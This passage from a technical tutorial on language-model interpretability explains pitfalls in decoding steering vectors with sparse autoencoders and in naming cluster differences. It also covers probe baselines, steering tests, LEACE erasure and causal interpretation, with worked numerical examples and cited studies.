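Putting Δ through the encoder and reading off the latents that fire gives misleading results. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show why. They computed a mean difference between Gemma 2 2B activations on 340 pairs of prompts about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They then encoded this vector and, for comparison, a vector of zeros.

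| Latent number | Strength for the corrigibility vector | Strength for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| 7589 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| 2350 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

These four latents are among the five strongest for both vectors, so a name for the corrigibility vector based on this list would mostly describe a vector that contains nothing.

The encoder's biases cause this. Ordinary activations share a large component regardless of the text, and the encoder learns biases that cancel it. Subtracting one cluster's mean from the other's removes that component, but the encoder still adds the biases.

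Suppose a latent has a bias of 86, and eᵢ·h is always −80 in cluster A and −86 in cluster B. The latent's strength is then 6 in A and 0 in B, so the correct difference is 6. Encoding Δ adds the bias to eᵢ·Δ, which gives 6 + 86 = 92. Reversing the clusters gives −6 + 86 = 80 instead of −6. Scaling Δ to the length of a typical activation doesn't fix this, because it doesn't restore the part common to both clusters, which the subtraction removed.

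The encoder also can't output negative strengths. If a concept is more common in B than in A, its strength in Δ should be negative, but σ sets it to zero. Of the latents that fired on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative prompts, so the encoder can't represent about half of the relevant latents correctly.

A negative contribution can appear as a different concept. Latent 14004 fired strongly on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones, so the vector has a negative component along it. Latent 3517 points in nearly the opposite direction, with a cosine of −0.82 to latent 14004. If Δ were −5 times a unit vector along latent 14004, its component along latent 3517 would be −5 × −0.82 = 4.1. The encoder could then activate latent 3517, even though it rarely fired on either set of prompts.

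Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the activations on each side and subtracting afterwards. Let f̄ᵢ be a latent's average strength in a cluster. Because the decoder is linear, its constant c cancels and

Δ = Σᵢ (f̄ᵢ in A − f̄ᵢ in B) dᵢ + difference in average reconstruction error

This gives positive and negative contributions, and the encoder only receives activations of the kind it was trained on. We can also compute the last term, which is the part of Δ that the latents leave out. If the reconstruction errors differ systematically between the clusters, the autoencoder may have failed to represent part of the difference we want to name. The baseline *SAE-CAA* in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* also subtracts the average strengths and keeps the largest positive and negative differences.

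Some alternatives keep the decoder's dictionary but replace the encoder with an algorithm that searches for a few latents whose sum approximates Δ. Mayne and colleagues note that this avoids the problem with the biases, but the algorithm still has to allow negative strengths. Nearly opposite latents, such as 14004 and 3517, can then lead to different explanations of the same vector.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a small new autoencoder on difference vectors instead of activations, so difference vectors are its normal input. Its decoder has no constant term, so each reconstruction is just a weighted sum of dictionary directions. Because the weights can't be negative, the dictionary needs separate directions for opposite changes, such as more and less formality. The method requires a collection of difference vectors, and someone still has to work out what the new directions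 mean.

### A test with planted differences

Naming methods often produce plausible names, so tests with a known answer are especially useful. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) planted differences between pairs of image models. They compared two models on the same images rather than two clusters in one model, but several of the methods they tested are also used on clusters.

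In one test, both models learned to recognise handwritten digits, some upside down. One model had to give an upside-down digit the same label as the upright one, while the other had to give it a new label. A good explanation should therefore show that only the first model groups upright and upside-down digits together. K-means and a dictionary method called *non-negative matrix factorisation* returned groups of images that seemed unrelated to this difference.

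In another test, Kondapaneni and colleagues represented each bird image by its scores on 112 human-named concepts, then made a copy of this representation without the score for spotted wings. Matrix factorisation gave nearly identical explanations for the two versions, none of them related to spotted wings.

People usually display a dictionary entry by showing the images on which it is strongest, which can hide differences between models. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared an early version of a digit model (94% accuracy) with its final version (98%). Both versions had similar concepts for typical digits, and the strongest images for those concepts looked the same. The versions differed on ambiguous digits, but the concepts were weaker on those images, so the display never included them.

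Their own method, RDX, searches directly for differences between the models. For every image, it ranks the other images by distance in each model, then looks for groups whose members are much closer together in one model than in the other. RDX displayed the mixed digits and the birds with and without spotted wings, as expected. It also had the highest success rate, but this measures how often pairs of displayed images are closer in the intended model, which is what RDX selects for. The displayed images are therefore better evidence than the score.

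Two clusters in one model share a dictionary, so we don't have to match similar concepts from two models. But describing a latent by its strongest examples can still mislead us. Suppose a latent fires most strongly on dogs but also fires weakly on furry blankets, and one cluster has more blankets. Comparing firing frequencies would correctly select this latent, but a description based on its strongest examples would make us report that the cluster has more dogs. This mistake is less likely if the language model writes the description from examples in the two clusters, with activation strengths typical of those clusters.

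### Are latents a good vocabulary?

The main argument for latents is that they can suggest concepts nobody had thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that sparse autoencoders may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but good ones for discovering unknown concepts, and that this distinction reconciles the mixed results.

Jiang and colleagues, for instance, studied 10,000 examples from the data used to train the language model Tulu-3. They found that latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a system for typesetting formulas) in the prompts tended to occur with a latent for hope in the responses. Those responses contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Using new prompts, they confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned to write this phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a named character. A search using only a language model had missed the connection.

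Latents also divide the difference between the clusters into several parts, whereas a single direction only ranks the texts on one scale. Latents can show, for example, that one cluster is more formal and contains more tables and fewer questions.

A difference can only appear in the results if the autoencoder's dictionary has latents for it, which depends on the autoencoder's training data. A broad latent may also fail to fire on examples that a narrower one covers, a problem called *feature absorption*. If the latent for animals doesn't fire on dogs because dogs have their own latent, a cluster with more dogs could appear to have fewer animals.

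The dictionary also depends on the random weights from which training starts, so two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different latents. One might have a single latent for legal language, while another has separate ones for contracts and court rulings. Both are valid, but the list of the ten latents that differ most between the clusters may change with the random seed. Latents' index numbers don't correspond across dictionaries, so latents have to be matched by their directions or by the texts that activate them. Repeating the analysis with a second autoencoder and keeping only the concepts that appear both times guards against names that depend on one dictionary.

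For these reasons, latents are better for suggesting concept names than for showing that those names are correct. Ordinary probes sometimes reveal the same thing, so it is worth reading the inputs that score highest and lowest on a probe before training an autoencoder just for this purpose.

### Testing a proposed name

We can test a name from any of these methods by checking whether it predicts the cluster. We give a judge, either a person or a language model, the proposed description and one held-out text at a time, without revealing which cluster the text belongs to. The judge answers whether the description fits. If it fits a share p_A of the texts in A and p_B of those in B, the AUROC of the judge's answers is

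AUROC = 0.5 + (p_A − p_B)/2

AUROC counts a pair of texts, one from each cluster, as half correct if the description fits both or neither. For example, if the description fits 70% of the texts in cluster A and 30% of those in cluster B, its AUROC is 0.70. If a probe on the activations reaches 0.95 on the same texts, the description accounts for only part of what separates the clusters.

By this measure, Grok-4's tendency to ask for more context has an AUROC of about 0.73 for distinguishing its answers from GPT-5's. Jiang and colleagues counted a hypothesis as valid if the frequencies differed by more than one percentage point. A hypothesis that barely met this standard would have an AUROC of 0.505, which is almost useless for telling the groups apart, even if the difference is real. They also judged every response, including those that had suggested the hypotheses, so testing on held-out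 texts would be stricter.

The judge must apply the description itself, because a latent can separate the clusters even when its description does not. The Italian latent had an AUROC of 0.989, but a judge applying its description, "names of researchers and scientific authors", would probably find few such names in either cluster. A description that only restates the labels, such as "written by Grok", should not count as an explanation even if it predicts the cluster well.

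Errors by the judge usually make a good name look worse. Suppose the judge recognises the property in 90% of the texts that have it and correctly rejects 80% of those that don't. The measured difference p_A − p_B is then 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7 times the true one, so a true difference of 0.40 becomes 0.28. This assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates in both clusters. If it tends to call long texts formal and A has longer texts, the measured difference in formality can be positive even when the true one is zero. Comparing the judge's answers with human ratings on some texts from each cluster would show whether its error rates differ.

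A name can also predict the cluster without describing the direction. If the texts in A are both more formal and longer, "formal" will pass the test even if the direction responds only to length. We can check this by comparing the direction's scores for texts the judge called formal with those for texts it didn't, within each cluster so that the label is constant. If the direction tracks formality, the formal texts should score higher in both clusters, even among texts of similar length. The comparison needs enough formal and informal texts in each cluster, so it may be impossible for a name that fits nearly all of A and almost none of B.

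## Checking the explanation on new data and by intervention

A direction with a convincing name may still reflect chance features of the texts used to fit it, which refitting the probe on other texts can reveal. It may also track a surface property of the texts, which can be checked with suitable baselines and new kinds of text. Testing whether the model uses the direction requires changing the model's activations.

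### Refitting on other texts

The easiest check is to split the texts into two halves, fit the direction on each half, and compute the cosine between the two directions. Texts on the same topic should go into the same half, because topics shared between the halves would otherwise raise the cosine.

Said and colleagues did this in their study of sentiment in three languages, for both the mean difference and the weights of a logistic probe, with about 30 pairs of messages in each half. The table gives the average cosines for one small model, Gemma 4 E2B, and the accuracy of another probe at that layer on new topics.

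| Language | Mean difference, cosine between halves | Probe weights, cosine between halves | Accuracy on new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.858 | 0.516 | 98% |
| Hausa | 0.708 | 0.298 | 77% |
| Yoruba | 0.105 | −0.016 | 63% |

The English probe made almost no mistakes, but the weights from the two halves were about 60 degrees apart. In Yoruba, neither direction was stable enough to interpret, so a list of concepts based on either would mostly describe sampling noise.

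If the errors in the two halves are unrelated, we can estimate each half's cosine with the direction that unlimited data would give by taking the square root of the cosine between the halves. For English, this estimate is about 0.93 for the mean difference and 0.72 for the weights.

The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, Δ, because Said and colleagues chose the layers where it was most stable. They also used a fixed penalty on the probe weights, and a stronger one would have moved the weights closer to Δ.

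Splitting the data once isn't enough, because the result can depend on the split. Said and colleagues used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement. When they changed which topics were in each group, the agreement for the Yoruba mean difference in this model ranged from −0.12 to 0.28, and the procedure selected 12 different layers. Bootstrap samples, which draw texts with replacement, are a poor substitute for separate halves. Any given text has about a 40% chance of appearing in both of two samples, so the cosine between directions computed from two such samples overstates how well the direction would replicate.

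A stable direction can still reflect a confound. For example, one of the Yoruba directions that Said and colleagues found tracked sentence length. To avoid this confound, they excluded any layer where the sentiment direction had an absolute cosine of 0.15 or more with a sentence-length direction. This excluded every layer for one combination of model, language and extraction method.

### Baselines other than chance

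If we shuffle the cluster labels before fitting the probe, its score on held-out data should be near chance. A consistently higher score suggests that information has leaked from the training data to the test data. In three shuffles of their data on conflicting instructions, Balp-Straffon and colleagues got balanced accuracies of 0.494 to 0.498. When there are many activations per text, we should shuffle the labels of whole texts. If every token gets its own random label, knowing which text a token came from doesn't help predict its label, so the test can't detect leaks caused by having tokens from the same text in both the training and test data.

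*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a related baseline for probes that predict grammatical properties of words, such as whether a word is a noun. In a *control task*, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always have label 3. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They found that linear probes tended to be more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on the real task. For clusters of texts, we could give each topic a random label and test the probe on other texts about the same topics.

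A random direction is another common baseline, and it can score well above 0.5. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated and the cluster means differ by one standard deviation in each coordinate. A random direction then typically separates the clusters by about one standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of roughly 0.76. Clusters from different sources can easily differ in this way. As with the evaluation-awareness direction, beating a random direction is weak evidence of what the fitted direction represents.

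We can also probe an untrained copy of the network as a baseline. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) did this with DINOv3, an image model, in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They generated scenes with people and animals at known positions and fitted linear probes to predict those positions. With a fixed regularisation penalty, the probes explained 88% of the variance with the trained network and 33% with a randomly initialised one. When they tuned the penalty, the untrained network reached 66%. The fixed penalty had restricted its probes more because its features had lower variance, so a baseline needs as much tuning as the probe it is compared with.

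#### Surface features

The most informative baseline is often a classifier that uses only surface features. In the data on conflicting instructions, Balp-Straffon and colleagues' best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.97, 47 points above chance. But a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which demand came from the system prompt reached 0.80, because some types of conflict nearly always have the same winner. The activations added 17 points over this baseline. In two other models, they added 20 and 16 points.

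Shuffling the labels can't reveal this problem because it also breaks the link between the labels and the surface features. The shuffled score would be 0.50 even if the probe had learned only the type of conflict.

The surface classifier may have been too weak. It was a logistic regression that added separate contributions from each feature, with no interaction terms. If a model always prefers plain prose to JSON and Spanish to English, whoever asks for them, the winner depends on the combination of conflict type and who made which demand, which this regression can't capture. A classifier with an interaction term for the two might score above 0.80 and reduce the 17-point gain. Scoring the probe separately for each combination of conflict type and assignment of demands would be a more direct test.

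### New wordings and new combinations

Held-out texts from the same collection usually have the same confounds as the training texts. A stronger test uses texts that contain either the concept or a likely confound, but not both.

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models answer questions and then reply "Yes" or "No" when asked whether their answers were correct. Their direction was the difference between the mean standardised activations for correct and incorrect answers, taken just before the reply. Its AUROC on new questions averaged 0.815 over 14 combinations of model and dataset.

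They then asked the model whether the answer was *incorrect*. The AUROC of the same direction fell to 0.650, and in one combination it fell to 0.174, meaning the direction usually ranked correct answers below incorrect ones. This is probably because, under the original question, a correct answer usually meant that the model was about to reply "Yes", so the mean difference included both the judgment and the reply. Negating the question separated the two, which new data with the original question could not have done.

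Jang and colleagues also found a way to remove most of the unwanted part. They took activations for the same input under two different instructions and subtracted one from the other. The answer being judged is the same in both, so the difference reflects the instructions. They found the few directions along which these differences varied most (usually about eight) and removed the original direction's component in the space they span. This component made up about half of the original direction's squared length. The remaining direction had an AUROC of 0.802 on the negated question, compared with 0.805 for a direction fitted on that question. The method required no correctness labels to find the directions to remove, but it did require negated questions from other tasks.

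Neither weights nor mean differences did clearly better on this test. A tuned logistic probe beat the mean difference on the negated question, scoring 0.732, but did worse when the model had to reply "A" or "B" (0.774 against 0.798). The choice of layer mattered more. Halfway through the network, the mean difference had an AUROC of about 0.78 on both the original and the negated question, so its name would have been more accurate there than at the last layer.

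#### Combinations that the training data lack

A direction can also fail when familiar concepts occur together for the first time. Suppose every text in cluster A contains concepts 1 and 2, and every text in B contains concepts 2 and 3. Then

Δ = (c₁ + c₂) − (c₂ + c₃) = c₁ − c₃

A researcher who wanted a detector for concept 1 gets one whose score also drops when concept 3 is present. If the three vectors have equal length and are at right angles, a text that contains concepts 1 and 3 lies exactly on the boundary.

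In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem with more concepts than coordinates, so the concept vectors had to overlap. On combinations missing from the training data, linear probes were 83% accurate. *Sparse coding*, which searches for a few dictionary directions that add up to each activation, was 92% accurate with up to 500 concepts. When they gave it the true concept vectors, accuracy was about 97%. With many more concepts, sparse coding couldn't learn the right directions and did worse than the linear probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

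These results show that linear probes can fail on new combinations, but not how often they fail in language models. On eight text-classification datasets with activations from Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding was on average only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than linear probes, but those tests contained no deliberately withheld combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. We can build a small one by writing honest and deceptive texts in formal and informal styles, leaving formal deceptive texts out of training, and checking whether the probe scores them as more deceptive than formal honest ones.

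#### Does good decoding mean the concept is linear?

Kutluozen and colleagues rendered the same scenes in two visual styles and tested probes fitted on one style on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for the trained network, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained network. The trained network's directions therefore partly carried over to the new style.

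They also reversed the regression and predicted the activations from the positions. This explained 18% of the variance in the trained network's activations and 2% in the untrained network's. For two clusters, the equivalent number is the share of the total variance that comes from the difference between the means:

p(1 − p)|Δ|² / total variance

For the eight points from the first section, this is 2.5/5.5, or 45%.

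Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation. A linear probe can recover nearly any smooth property from a wide random network, and it can fail on overlapping concepts even if the network adds their vectors together. The claim that accuracy is insufficient depends on a demanding definition of "linear representation", under which the chosen concepts must account for most of the variance. A language model could have a clear direction for deception that contributes only a tiny share of the variance, and that direction could still explain how two clusters differ. The paper's experiments also used only image models. The result is best read as a reason not to infer from a good probe that the concept is one of the main ways the model organises its inputs.

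### Steering

*Steering* adds a direction v to the activations while the model runs. We choose a layer and replace the activation h at selected tokens with h + αv. We try several values of α and compare each output with that of an unsteered run. We then repeat this with random directions of the same length as v to see what any change of that size would do.

We also have to read the outputs. In one of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B appeared to obey the system prompt at a rate of 0.28 with steering and 0.13 without it. But 98% of those steered outputs were repetition loops, so the main comparison counted only coherent answers.

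At the layer they used, the Fisher direction separated the clusters best, but steering with it raised compliance only from 0.132 to 0.156. Steering with the average of four logistic probes, each fitted on one type of conflict, gave the highest compliance, 0.530. They tested steering on the same four types, so it is unclear whether the averaged direction would work on others. On those four types, it had almost no effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict type and assignment of demands.

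A good detector can steer badly because a step along w may barely move the activation along Δ, the direction in which the clusters differ. A step of length 1 along w moves the activation along Δ by the cosine of the angle between w and Δ, which is 0.71 in the eight-point example. If the cosine is 0.02, nearly the whole step is perpendicular to Δ and may disrupt other computations.

Sadeghi and Becker tested how general this is, using the family of directions (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ that runs from the Fisher discriminant to the mean difference. They steered three language models towards true answers and positive sentiment, and measured how much steering along each direction changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences. They then compared the directions at strengths that changed these predictions by the same amount, so that no direction would appear more effective just because it disturbed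 the model more.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. Probing worked best with λ near τ, the average within-cluster variance per coordinate, and steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ. Repeating the experiment at ten layers gave the same ordering in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and layer.

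The size of the gap depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction had a 27 to 56% larger effect. But when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. These results are a good reason to test a probe direction before steering with it, but they don't show that the mean difference is always best.

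#### Random directions can have real effects

Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards saying "I don't know" on factual questions. A model had answered some of these questions wrongly but could answer them correctly when sampled several times. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these answers in the three models, while steering along random directions with the same side effect corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. The corrections are therefore weak evidence that steering helped the models retrieve facts.

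On questions where the model's wrong answers were inconsistent, steering had the intended effect of raising the rate of "I don't know", by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for random directions.

#### Steering can support the wrong name

Jang and colleagues added their correctness direction to the activations three quarters of the way through the network. They set the dose in standard deviations of the activations along that direction, then measured the logit of the reply meaning "correct" minus the logit of the reply meaning "incorrect".

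| Reply for correct / incorrect | Change in logit difference per unit | Same, for a direction from shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Yes / No | 2.39 | 0.002 |
| A / B | 1.30 | 0.001 |
| B / A | 0.46 | 0.005 |

The direction clearly had a larger effect than one fitted to shuffled labels, and random directions had even smaller effects. But if it represented only correctness, the effect shouldn't depend on which letter stands for "correct". Suppose steering adds J to the logit difference through the model's judgment and L through a preference for the letter A, whatever the letter means. Then J + L = 1.30 when A means "correct" and J − L = 0.46 when B does, so J is 0.88 and L is 0.42. About a third of the effect in the A / B format would then be unrelated to correctness.

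The effect also depends on the layer. At 90% of the network's depth, the effect in the B / A format was −0.16, so steering towards "correct" slightly favoured the reply that meant "incorrect". Testing only one format, or only one layer, could have supported a misleading name.

### Erasure

Steering tests whether adding a direction can change the output. *Erasure* tests whether the output changes when a difference between the clusters is gone. The simplest version removes the component of each activation along a direction u of length 1:

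h′ = h − (u·h)u

The mean difference changes in the same way:

Δ′ = Δ − (u·Δ)u

This is zero only if u points along Δ. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear probe can achieve a lower loss than any constant prediction if and only if the cluster means differ. Removing the probe's weight direction w therefore leaves linearly readable information unless w points along Δ.

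We can see this with the eight points. After removing a direction, only the position at right angles to it remains.

| Direction removed | Remaining score | Scores in A | Scores in B | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (2, −1) | h₁ + 2h₂ | 12, 10, 6, 4 | 7, 5, 1, −1 | 0.81 |
| Mean difference (3, 1) | −h₁ + 3h₂ | 5, 3, 1, −1 | 5, 3, 1, −1 | 0.50 |

Removing the weight direction w makes the original probe give every activation the same score, but a new probe can still separate the clusters. Removing the mean difference Δ, which is also the direction of this probe's activation pattern, makes the two clusters identical. With thousands of coordinates, removing w may reduce the difference between the clusters even less. If the cosine between w and Δ is 0.02, removing w takes away only 0.04% of Δ's squared length.

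One way around this is to fit a probe, remove its direction, fit another, and continue until no probe works. That can take many rounds and remove much else. LEACE equalises the means in a single step while changing the activations as little as possible. For two clusters, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·Δ)] Δ

where w is the Fisher discriminant and μ is the mean of all the activations. The fraction uses the weights to estimate how far the activation lies towards A, and the subtraction moves it back along the mean difference. LEACE thus uses w for measuring and Δ for moving.

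For example, μ is (2.5, 1.5) for the eight points. The activation (6, 3) in A differs from μ by (3.5, 1.5), so the fraction is (2×3.5 − 1.5)/5 = 1.1. LEACE subtracts 1.1 times Δ, which moves the point to (2.7, 1.9). The fraction for (3, 2) in B is only 0.1, and that point also moves to (2.7, 1.9). The average squared change over all eight points is 4.5. Removing the component of h − μ along Δ instead would also equalise the means, but the average squared change would be 5.

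LEACE doesn't guarantee that the information is gone, because later layers can turn a remaining non-linear difference back into a linear one, as Fel and colleagues found on Waterbirds. After erasure, we should therefore refit a linear probe, try a non-linear one and repeat both at later layers. That the original probe fails is poor evidence of erasure, as the eight-point example shows.

Erasure also has to remove the right difference. Jang and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about which instruction the model had received, to try to make the correctness direction work under the negated question. The median AUROC stayed at about 0.69. LEACE equalises the mean activations of the instructions, which shifts all the activations under one instruction by about the same amount and so hardly changes their ranking. When they instead removed directions computed from the paired differences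 between instructions, the median rose to 0.81.

### What follows about causes

How a researcher formed the clusters limits which causal claims the data can support. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) gives the rules for brain recordings and distinguishes experiments in which the researcher sets the stimulus from those in which the label is the subject's response. For language models, the equivalent distinction is between clusters defined by the input, such as honest and deceptive instructions, and clusters defined by the output, such as whether the model obeyed the system prompt.

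| Feature of the activations | Clusters defined by the input | Clusters defined by the output |
|---|---|---|
| Differs between the clusters | The input affects it | Inconclusive |
| Doesn't differ | The input doesn't affect it | It isn't a cause of the output |
| Helps the classifier, given the other features | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Differs, but doesn't help given the others | The input affects it only through other features | It isn't a direct cause of the output |

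The rules assume that the researcher assigns the inputs at random and that opposing effects don't cancel exactly. "Differs" means any statistical relation, even if the means are equal.

The third row applies to probe weights, which on their own support no causal conclusion in either kind of experiment. Under these rules, a suppressor, which has weight but doesn't differ between the clusters, is neither an effect of the input nor a cause of the output. A feature that differs between output-defined clusters could be a cause of the output, or something else could influence both. In the data on conflicting instructions, that could be the type of conflict.

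An intervention can separate these possibilities, since we change the activation ourselves. If steering along v changes the output much more than matched random directions do, the later layers respond to v at that layer and strength. The model may still make little use of v in ordinary operation, because steering can push activations well beyond their normal range. A gentler test replaces only the component along v with the one from another example h*:

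h′ = h − (v·h)v + (v·h*)v

where v has length 1. Fel and colleagues use this swap as one measure of whether a model relies on a concept. It keeps the component within its natural range, although the combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual. Like steering, it also changes any confound that lies along v.

Failed interventions are harder to interpret. If steering along w has no effect, w may be a poor direction for moving activations, as the Fisher direction was for Llama. The layer could also be too late, or the steering too weak. If erasing a concept at one layer leaves the output unchanged, the model may have a copy of it at other tokens or rebuild it from a non-linear difference. A null result is more convincing if the same procedure changes the output for another concept that the model is known to use, and if no probe can recover the erased concept at later layers.

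The table lists the checks for each kind of claim. Each row also requires the checks in the rows above it.

| Claim | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| "The clusters are separable" | A good score on texts kept out of training; a score near chance with shuffled labels; for clusters found by an algorithm, a comparison with data that have no groups |
| "The clusters differ in X" | A mean difference or pattern that agrees between halves of the data; a better score than a classifier given only surface features; success on texts in which X and its likely confounds come apart; a held-out test of the name X |
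| "The model uses X" | A larger effect from steering along the mean difference than from random and shuffled-label directions with equal side effects; a similar effect when the answer format changes; a change in output when X is swapped or erased, with refitted probes to confirm the erasure |
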